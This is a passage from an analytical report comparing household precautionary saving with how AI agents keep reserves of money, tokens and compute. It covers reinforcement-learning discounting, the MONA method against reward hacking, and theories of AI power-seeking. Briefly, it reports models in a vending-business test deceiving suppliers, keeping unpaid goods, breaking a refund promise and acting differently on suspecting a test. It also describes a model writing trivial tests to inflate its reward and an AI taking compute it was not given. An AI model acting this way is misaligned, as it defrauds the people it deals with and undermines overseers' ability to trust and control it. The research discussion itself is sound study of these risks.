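| Considers it half the time, wants to spend 7% | 3.5% | 53.5% | 7% |
| Considers it one time in ten, wants to spend 35% | 3.5% | 93.5% | 35% |

The agent might treat a default as a recommendation, so the researcher should state in the prompt that it was picked at random. The goods must also be worth buying. Duffy and Orland's formula for turning consumption into payoffs would work here because it lets the researcher compute the best amount to save. The researcher should also vary the order of the options, since some models favor whichever comes first.

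The same model should then run the lending company with a standing order to seek funding whenever cash falls below six months of expenses. If the model leaves the order in place and the company survives, its earlier failures were probably due to inaction. If it cancels the order to avoid diluting the shareholders, it has made a decision, though perhaps a bad one. Some runs should display the current cash balance every month to test whether the model fails to seek funding because it is working from old figures.

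Downes and colleagues propose another control for their study. Agents would see the same reserve and the same arithmetic but stay in the game if they went broke. If they took just as much as agents facing removal, the threat of removal would have had no effect. For windfalls, the researcher could also vary the risk to agents' future wages. A precautionary saver should keep more of the money when its wages are riskier, while an agent that never considers the risk will keep the same amount either way.

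## Whether training removes undersaving

A household may never get the chance to correct a bad saving rule because its members live only once, but a reinforcement learning system can practice the same task thousands of times. If running out of money or computing power lowers the system's reward, training should remove undersaving (holding less than the amount that would earn the most reward), even if the system has poor foresight.

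### How much practice people need

In 2001, Allen and Carroll calculated how long people would need to learn to save by trial and error alone. Consumers in their simulation cannot borrow. They earn 1 a year on average, with a one-in-five chance of earning only 0.7 and the same chance of earning 1.3. They follow a simple rule:

spending = 1 + g × (cash on hand − target)

Cash on hand includes the current year's income, and g is the share of any gap from the target that the consumer closes in a year. The best version of the rule has a g of 0.23 and a target of 1.24 years' income, which means keeping a buffer of about a quarter of a year's income. Following it forever instead of the perfect rule is as bad for the consumer as a one-time loss of 0.3 percent of a year's income. Spending everything every year is as bad as a one-time loss of 57 percent.

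The rule is easy to follow but very hard to find. The consumers chose among 400 versions, including 20 good ones, which cost less than 5 percent of a year's income. To pick a good one at least 80 percent of the time, consumers had to try each version for 50 years, 200 times over, for a total of 4 million years. Comparing just four versions would still take about 10,000 years. The search takes this long because the benefits of saving a little more are spread over many later years, and good or bad luck with income easily hides them.

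People can also learn in ways other than trial and error, and Yıldızoğlu, Sénégas and colleagues (2014) simulated some of these in *Learning the optimal buffer-stock consumption rule of Carroll*. Simulated consumers who only adapted to results or imitated each other still saved badly, but those who formed expectations from a mental model of their situation did much better.

Real people can learn much faster than Allen and Carroll's consumers if someone explains the problem to them. *Learning and Visceral Temptation in Dynamic Saving Experiments* (Brown, Chua and Camerer, 2009) describes experiments in which students played through simulated lifetimes with uncertain incomes. *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (Brown, 2008) contains an earlier version with the details. In the first experiment, 72 students in Singapore and California each played seven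 lifetimes of 30 periods and earned money according to how well they spread their spending. High spending early in a lifetime also made later spending less enjoyable, so saving early was important.

Half of the students could learn only from their own experience. In their first lifetime, they spent too much until about period 20. By the fourth, their spending was statistically indistinguishable from the best possible given their earlier choices. The other half first saw the records of three earlier players: the most successful, the least successful and one chosen at random. These students saved almost optimally from the first lifetime.

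The students had advantages that most households lack. They knew the odds of each income, and a screen showed how many points each level of spending would earn. They were unusually good at analytical thinking. Their progress still shows that inexperience can look like present bias. Brown fitted the β and δ model to the choices of students who learned alone, assuming that they had no present bias by the seventh lifetime. If they were naive, their estimated β rose from 0.42 in the first lifetime to 0.78 in the fourth.

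The second experiment tested whether people who have practiced saving can still give in to temptation. Researchers asked 52 students not to drink for four hours, then had them eat salty snacks. The students played two lifetimes for money and then one for sips of cola. Some received each sip immediately after choosing it, while others waited ten minutes. Those who drank immediately overspent more in the early periods and ended up with 179 milliliters on average, compared with 226 for those who waited. The difference was barely statistically significant in the simplest test, but clearer after adjusting for how well each student had played for money.

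Both groups had practiced equally, so inexperience does not explain the difference. Estimates of β for the students who drank immediately averaged 0.62 to 0.72. Practice can correct mistakes about how much to save, but it may not remove a strong wish to consume now. In an AI system, the reward and the discount factor γ determine how much later results count. Training teaches the system to do well by those standards and will not correct the standards if they put too little weight on the future.

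### How reinforcement learning could teach saving

A simple form of reinforcement learning has four steps:

1. The system plays an episode. At each step it sees its situation, takes an action and receives a reward r, until the episode ends at step T.
2. The training program adds up the rewards from each action onward, multiplying by γ once for each step of delay: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
3. It subtracts b, the total it expected from that situation.
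4. It adjusts the system's weights φ to make the action more likely if G was above b, and less likely if G was below it:

new φ = φ + λ × (G − b) × ∇log π

Here π is the probability that the system gave to the action it took, λ is the learning rate, and ∇log π measures how each weight affects the logarithm of that probability.

Suppose that setting aside some money costs c in reward now. A shock arrives k steps later with probability p, and the reserve then prevents a loss of L. If the episode lasts long enough to include the shock, saving changes G on average by

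pγᵏL − c

Training makes saving more likely only if this is positive. If the episode ends before the shock, the first term disappears and saving only lowers the reward. Any money left at the end is also wasted, unless it counts toward the reward.

For example, let c be 1, p be 5 percent and L be 200. Without discounting, the reserve is worth 10 on average, ten times its cost. But with a γ of 0.99, a payoff 500 steps away is weighted by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.0066. This reduces the reserve's value to 0.07, so training teaches the system to spend the money. At this γ, saving is worthwhile only if the shock comes within 229 steps. With a γ of 0.999, the weight at 500 steps is 0.61 and the reserve is worth about 6.

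Training can remove undersaving only if emergencies occur during training and the benefit of having saved arrives before the episode ends and before discounting makes it negligible. The system also has to apply what it learned to new situations.

### Shocks that never occur in training

Rare shocks can easily be missing from training. If a shock has a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring in each episode, the probability of never seeing it in 5,000 episodes is

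(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

In that case, holding a reserve for this shock lowers the system's reward during training and never brings any benefit, so the system learns to stop holding one. Homeowners who cancel flood insurance after several dry years may be learning in a similar way.

Seeing the shock may not be enough either, because the system must be holding a reserve when the shock comes to learn that reserves help. Suppose the shock is ten times as common, with a 1-in-1,000 chance per episode, and the system happens to try a large reserve in 1 episode out of 20. The two coincide in 1 episode out of 20,000, so there is a 78 percent chance that they never coincide in 5,000 episodes.

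More training would help, but it can take a lot of compute. A system needs about 30,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of encountering the 1-in-10,000 shock at least once. A single run of the simulated business in *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) takes more than 20 million tokens, so 30,000 runs would take more than 600 billion.

Developers could instead add the shock to training more often than it really happens. If it appears in 1 episode out of 10 instead of 1 in 10,000, the system will train on it hundreds of times. But the system will also learn to save as if the shock were a thousand times more common than it is, unless the training program gives those episodes about a thousandth of their normal weight. Developers can do this only for shocks they have thought of.

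### When running out costs too little

The training argument also assumes that running out of resources always lowers reward by enough to matter. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is not always true. In its model, an agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and the task ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent can lose no more than it has, so if it holds $10, a loss of $20 and a loss of $1,000 both cost it $10.

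The value of an action therefore has two parts: the average immediate reward, with losses capped at the budget, and the value of the remaining steps if the agent survives. The cap makes gambling more attractive because someone else bears any loss beyond the budget. But an agent with no budget cannot earn anything more, so the value of the remaining steps makes it more cautious.

An agent with a large budget can ignore both effects and simply choose the action with the best average reward. When its budget is small, its choice depends on how much of the task remains. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that it will choose the action most likely to keep it going for another step if that action improves its chance of survival by at least

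(ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max

Here ε is the most immediate reward the agent could give up by being cautious, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values of the remaining steps across the budgets it might have. Suppose ε is 5 and the rest of the task is worth between 90 and 100. The agent is certain to choose the cautious action if that action raises its chance of survival by 15 percentage points. If the task is much longer and the rest is worth between 990 and 1,000, an increase of 1.5 points is enough.

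In a game with two coins, the number of remaining steps can change which coin to choose. A player starts with $1. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money.

| First choice, with the best choices afterward | Average final wealth, 3 rounds | Average final wealth, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Silver coin | $6.50 | $11.00 |
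| Gold coin | $6.88 | $10.00 |

With three rounds, the player should start with the gold coin, even though it has a 50 percent chance of ending the game immediately. With ten rounds, the player should start with silver, because a loss would forfeit too many later chances to earn. Training on short episodes could therefore teach a system to gamble when it is almost broke, and it might do the same in a job where its owner has to pay the full loss.

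Raising the penalty for a large loss doesn't help in this model, because the agent still loses only what it has. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding safer actions instead. Subtracting the full loss from the reward during training, even when it exceeded the agent's budget, would also remove the incentive to gamble, but the model doesn't allow this.

The researchers gave the coin game to five language models from 2024 and 2025. When the game had ten rounds, all five chose silver. When it had three, the three models that reason before answering chose gold if the prompt told them to compute as much as they needed, but silver if it told them to answer quickly. The two models that don't reason first chose silver. Less computing made the models more cautious, as the argument about limited agents predicts, but not because they were allowing for their own limits. At least one compared the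 coins' average payoffs without noticing that its losses were capped. The researchers asked only about the first move and describe these tests as informal.

The theory assumes that the agent knows all the odds and plans perfectly. It describes the behavior that successful training would produce, but not whether a system would learn that behavior in a realistic number of episodes.

### A simulated vending business

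Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, measures how well recent models manage money over a long task. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, trying to earn as much as possible. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. According to Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, some suppliers try to exploit the model, deliveries can fail and customers may demand refunds.

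Runs in the first version of the test often failed. Petersson reported in early 2025 that every model sometimes forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in a pointless loop. Scores on the second version have risen a lot since then. The table combines figures from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, its September post and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

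| Developer | Model | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Newer models do not always do better. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5, but the drop may be due to chance, since the leaderboard's margin for Opus 5 alone is about $2,100. All the models earned far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn.

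These scores are weak evidence about precautionary saving because money is the goal of the test. A model that ends the year with $15,000 has met that goal, but its balance doesn't show whether it would keep money in reserve while pursuing a different one. A model can also reach a high balance without keeping a large buffer during the year, since it can earn more by spending its cash on stock that sells quickly.

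Rewarding a model only for its final balance would reinforce dishonest ways of making money along with good planning. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer and then did not, reasoning that "every dollar matters".

The scores also can't show that training caused the improvement, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. In a stronger test, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same business, with supply failures in only one copy's training, and compare how much cash each held before a failure. They could then give both copies a different task with a limited token budget to see whether the lesson carried over.

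Training may not remove undersaving. The thirsty students had practiced saving for money, yet still overspent when they could drink immediately. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper about the test and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as traps. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. Its suspicion of the test may explain the small orders better than any fear of running out of money.

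### Training that shortens the horizon

Developers can make a system shortsighted without meaning to. If they train it on episodes of 50 steps, it gets no credit for anything it saves for step 51. They may also choose a low γ because it helps a program with an inaccurate model of the world, as in the planning experiments described earlier. In both cases, the system may learn to spend more than its owner, who cares about longer periods, would want.

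In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose doing this on purpose for safety. The method aims to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some reward hacks take several steps, such as tampering with a sensor and then collecting reward for its false readings. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such plans because it credits early actions with later rewards.

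MONA gives each action credit only for its own immediate reward and for an approval score. The score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its actual results. The system therefore chooses the action that maximizes

immediate reward + approval

This is equivalent to setting γ to zero and adding the overseer's judgment of later consequences to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, while ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to influence all of them.

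In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, so its measured reward rose while the quality of its code stayed low. With MONA, it had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The two experiments with language models had only two steps per episode, and a third used a simple grid world with longer episodes.

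None of the experiments involved saving, but the earlier example shows how a system's saving under MONA could depend mainly on the overseer's foresight. Setting money aside costs 1 now and is worth 10 on average if a shock may come 500 steps later. Under MONA, the system learns to save if the overseer's approval for doing so is above 1, however distant the shock. If the overseer overlooks the shock and gives no approval, the system learns to spend the money, even if the shock comes soon and often.

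This could help developers who worry about AI systems acquiring resources, because training would no longer teach a system to build up reserves for reasons its overseers don't understand. It would also prevent the system from discovering that it needs a larger reserve than its overseers think. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss of performance and do not recommend the method for current systems. They also warn that it removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning, so a model could still make long plans because of habits it acquired in other ways.

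### What models learn from human text

Before reinforcement learning begins, language models acquire many of their habits in pretraining, which trains them to predict human text. If a writer is about to spend next month's rent on a holiday, the most accurate prediction is that they spend it. A model can therefore learn to imitate undersaving even though it gains nothing from the money.

Later training will correct a habit of undersaving only where it lowers reward. If none of the training tasks involves running short, the habit may remain.

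But much of what people write about saving is advice to save more. GPT-5.2 seems to have learned from such advice to recommend fixed saving rates and large emergency funds, and it advises people who have lost their jobs to save too much. Pretraining could therefore lead a model to save too much or too little, depending on whether it acts like an adviser or like an ordinary spender.

Pretraining can also make up for some of what reinforcement learning misses. A shock that never occurs in 5,000 training episodes may still appear in many of the pretraining data's accounts of bankruptcies, floods and failed suppliers. Students who saw three other players' records saved well from their first lifetime, and a language model's training data covers far more than three lives. The model may still fail to use this information, just as people who know about floods often fail to use that knowledge when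 deciding whether to buy insurance. GPT-5.4's training data presumably included accounts of lenders that ran out of cash, but its simulated company still went broke in every run.

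## How far the comparison between households and AI systems holds

A household and an AI agent can both run out of reserves, but not necessarily for the same reasons. Households enjoy what they buy, struggle with long calculations, own their savings and suffer when the money is gone. Some of this may not apply to an AI agent.

### Temptation

A family that spends its emergency fund on a holiday enjoys the holiday. If an agent's operator judges only the finished task, the agent gains nothing comparable by using up its resources early, so it has no obvious reason to be present-biased.

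For an AI system, the closest thing to a household's temptation to spend may be thinking too long about the current step. In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that has to ration its reasoning. In their memory tests, the agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 steps. Before each step, a small controller granted it either 128 or 1,024 tokens. If the agent took all 20 steps and used every token it was granted, it could receive the larger grant at most six times.

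To train the controller, the researchers ran the rest of a task twice from the same point, once with each grant, and compared the results. The controller learned to make the larger grant only when the expected benefit exceeded a threshold, which rose as the remaining budget became tight.

| Tasks solved | Always the small grant | The large grant whenever the budget allowed | Controller decides |
|---|---|---|---|
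| Memory, key-value store | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory, vector store | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory, running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

Spending freely did at least as well as always economizing in five of the six tests, so this temptation, if it is one, rarely made results worse. Some of the differences are also tiny. In customer service, a difference of 2.5 percentage points is one conversation.

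When the agent did overspend, it had misjudged how much further thought would help. A controller with fewer than 5,000 parameters could reduce such mistakes without changing the language model. Better information would help a present-biased household less, because the household may already know what it is giving up. An agent could still acquire a real preference for early rewards if it were trained with a low discount factor or learned to imitate people who have that preference.

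### Calculating a reserve and noticing the need for one

Allen and Carroll's simulated consumers needed millions of years to find a good saving rule by trial and error. An agent that can write and run code could solve the same problem quickly by working backward from the last period, as economists do. The difficulty of the calculation is therefore a poor reason to expect a capable agent to save too little.

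But the agent first has to notice that it faces a saving problem and then estimate what it will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates. They recorded five language models solving box-pushing puzzles, answering search questions, fixing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own record up to a certain point and asked whether it could still finish and, if so, how much more it would need.

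In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and warnings usually came only in the last fifth. A solver given these estimates would recommend too small a reserve, even if its arithmetic were exact.

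Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at estimating their costs (the correlation was about 0.35). On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most correct answers, but its cost ranges contained the true figure 23 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Part of this weakness seems easy to fix. After training on examples, a small model's accuracy at recognizing whether a task was still feasible rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent. Predicting how much of the budget a task would need was harder, and even after further training, only 47 percent of the ranges it predicted contained the true figure. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026. Its models were also answering questions about past work, and they might track a budget more closely if they had to manage it.

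### What an agent can keep in reserve

A household's buffer is mostly money, which it owns and can keep for years. An agent's resources vary much more.

| Resource | Can the agent keep it for later? | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, and it may earn interest | The person or company the agent works for |
| Tokens | Usually only until the task ends | Whoever set the budget |
| Computer time | No, because an idle hour is lost | Whoever owns or rents the machine |
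| Remaining context, the room left for text the model can consider at once | Until the conversation ends | The developer, who sets the limit |
| Access to accounts and tools | Until someone withdraws it, and using it does not use it up | Whoever granted it |

In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), for example, each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor and 5 million tokens. It could save tokens by waiting, but the hours would pass anyway. The researchers also decided how much each use of tokens counted against the budget. Writing one token counted as much as rereading 20 tokens of text that the system had already stored.

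Tokens left over at the end of a task often have no value to an AI agent. The agents in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) have to answer as accurately as possible within a fixed budget, so they gain nothing by leaving tokens unused. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the prompt includes the number of tokens remaining after every step and an instruction to complete the task without exceeding the total. Such an agent has good reason to keep a reserve halfway through a task but none at the end, whereas a household always has future expenses to plan for.

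This difference shrinks when an AI agent runs a business for years, because the cash it manages works much like a household's savings, though the money belongs to someone else.

### How much compute to keep back

The two-period formula from the first section also applies to an agent that divides a token budget between two stages of a task. Suppose it has a budget B, and in the second stage it will lose some tokens to unforeseen problems. This loss has mean m and variance σ². The agent has no second income, so y₁ is B and μ is −m. It should keep back

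s = (B + m)/2 + aσ²/4 + ln(D)/(2a)

Here a measures how quickly additional tokens become less useful, and D is the chance that the second stage happens. The table sets a to 3 and uses a budget of 5 million tokens, measured in units of half the budget (2.5 million tokens).

| Expected loss to problems | Standard deviation of the loss | Chance of a second stage | Tokens to keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
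| 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.50 million |
| 500,000 | 0 | 100% | 2.75 million |
| 500,000 | 750,000 | 100% | 2.92 million |
| 500,000 | 750,000 | 70% | 2.77 million |
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 100% | 2.64 million |

The precautionary part is the difference between the second and third rows, about 170,000 tokens. The agent in the last row faces the same problems as the one in the third row but is too optimistic about them, much like the models Lin and colleagues tested. It reserves 275,000 too few tokens, even though it is neither impatient nor tempted.

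The formula fits tasks in which extra tokens become gradually less useful, but many tasks are pass-or-fail. If a final check needs 1 million tokens nine times out of ten and 3 million otherwise, a reserve of 2 million is no better than one of 1 million, so the agent should reserve either 1 million or 3 million. A slight increase in its uncertainty may not change its choice.

For a household, *a* reflects its members' preferences, but developers can partly choose it for an AI system. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of a model for which "money, compute, and other assets have steeply diminishing marginal utility". They specified the formula's exponential utility function, with an *a* of 0.01 per dollar. They then trained four models to answer, without seeing the description, as they would if they had seen it. The training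 worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models, and it carried over strongly to the Gemma models' choices about hours of processor time.

Because a also measures prudence, this training should increase precautionary saving. If a is 0.01 and the standard deviation of an agent's future income is $100, the agent should set aside $25. But the training also made all four models express a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which would lower D and reduce saving. Dhoot and colleagues did not test how much the models would save, so the overall effect is unknown.

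### Who pays for running out

A household that runs out of money may lose its home, but when an agent runs out, its task ends and its owner bears most of the loss. As the previous section described, Jarne Ornia and colleagues showed that an agent that cannot lose more than it holds may gamble when it is nearly broke. From the owner's point of view, such an agent keeps too small a reserve.

People are also partly protected from ruin, so the difference is one of degree. Means-tested benefits reduce the reward for saving, and an owner with little equity loses little by abandoning a flooded house. An AI agent also has good reason to avoid running out of resources if the rest of its task is valuable enough.

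An agent that cares only about its current task has no use for resources left over when the task ends. But an AI system's concerns could extend further into the future than its developers intended. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a system trained to be harmless that comes to care about preventing harm in the distant future. Such a system might want resources long after finishing its task.

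### Wanting a reserve and managing to keep one

People without savings may still want security. The Philippine savers who defaulted on their weekly deposits had wanted to save badly enough to risk a penalty, but no one could have known that from their bank balances alone.

An agent's small reserves are equally weak evidence about its goals. GPT-5.4's lending company ran out of cash even though the model had identified the danger in its first month. If such agents fail because they misjudge their needs or lose track of their cash, better estimates could lead them to hold much more even if their goals stay the same. Skill at a task is only weakly related to skill at estimating the resources it needs, so the two may not improve together. Developers should therefore not assume that an agent has no motive to accumulate resources just because it manages them badly today.

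The opposite mistake is to treat a large balance in the vending test, where money was the goal, as evidence of such a motive.

To find out why an agent saves too little, researchers could tell it the correct size for its reserve and give it a simple way to set that amount aside. If the agent then saves, its earlier shortfall was probably a failure of competence. If it understands the figure and still declines, it may have little interest in a reserve. The prompt should not recommend saving, because the agent might then save out of obedience.

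### From a buffer to power over others

Keeping back some of its own tokens does not make an agent a threat to anyone. Carlsmith lists three kinds of conditions for the more dangerous case, in which an AI system seeks power that people did not intend it to have:

- **Agency:** the system makes plans, its plans guide its behavior, it carries them out consistently, and it considers plans that involve seizing power.
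- **Motivation:** it cares about outcomes far enough in the future to gain the power and then use it.
- **Incentives:** seizing power looks better to it overall than its best alternative.

Keeping a buffer requires much less than seeking power does. An agent can follow a rule such as "keep back a tenth" without planning, and the reserve may be useful within minutes. Carlsmith points out that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers but lack the time. He thinks many useful tasks are too short for acquiring resources on a large scale to be worthwhile, though others, such as helping a company grow for five years, may be long enough. Limited foresight and a tendency to abandon plans would make power-seeking harder, even if they gave an agent more reason to keep a buffer.

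Carlsmith expects advanced agents to meet the first two kinds of conditions, or come close, because companies want systems that can carry out long projects. He is less sure about incentives. He compares the agent's choice to that of an employee who could try to steal $10 million, with a 50 percent chance of failing or getting caught. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure. An agent that stays within its own budget faces none of these risks, but one that takes computing power it wasn't given is making a choice like the employee's, even if it only wants a small reserve.

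Caution can lead an agent to keep a larger buffer and also make it less inclined to seize power. An agent with the utility function that Dhoot and colleagues used would prefer a certain $70 to a coin toss between nothing and unlimited wealth. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AI systems to be cautious in this way because people could then afford to pay even a badly aligned system to cooperate. It also suggests that such caution is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. The argument would fail for a system that saw control over people as the safest way to protect what it already had.

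In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes three claims, from weakest to strongest: resources would help with many goals, many agents will pursue resources, and many agents will pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that limited agents need larger reserves supports the second claim at most.

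The best-known formal result shows that, under most possible assignments of rewards, an ideal agent does at least as well by keeping its options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that developers do not choose rewards at random. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady, even though most ways of rearranging that person's values would favor harming her over helping her across the street. He also thinks such results describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so.

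In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad adds that language models understand such reasons. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. Its answer is weak evidence of how models behave, since in the vending test Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money.

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that AI systems would seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes or to change how likely they are. If extra money or computing power helped with every possible goal, any agent that maximizes expected utility would want more of it and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

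Real choices usually require trading one kind of power for another, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking can settle all of them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule one out and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25 percent and leave the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that fears only one outcome should rule it out. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second option, which gives it a 25 percent chance of success instead of 11 percent. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals therefore cannot predict its choice.

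Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. Most such agents would be tempted to seek it unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt had serious downsides. If many agents and institutions keep each other in check, the usefulness of power is a much weaker basis for predicting what agents will do.

An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, several friends ordering a pizza each have complete control over the order, because each would happily accept whatever toppings another suggested. Agents that want different things and will not give way are more likely to conflict. An agent can usually save tokens without depriving other people, but if computing power is scarce, a large reserve could leave others without enough.
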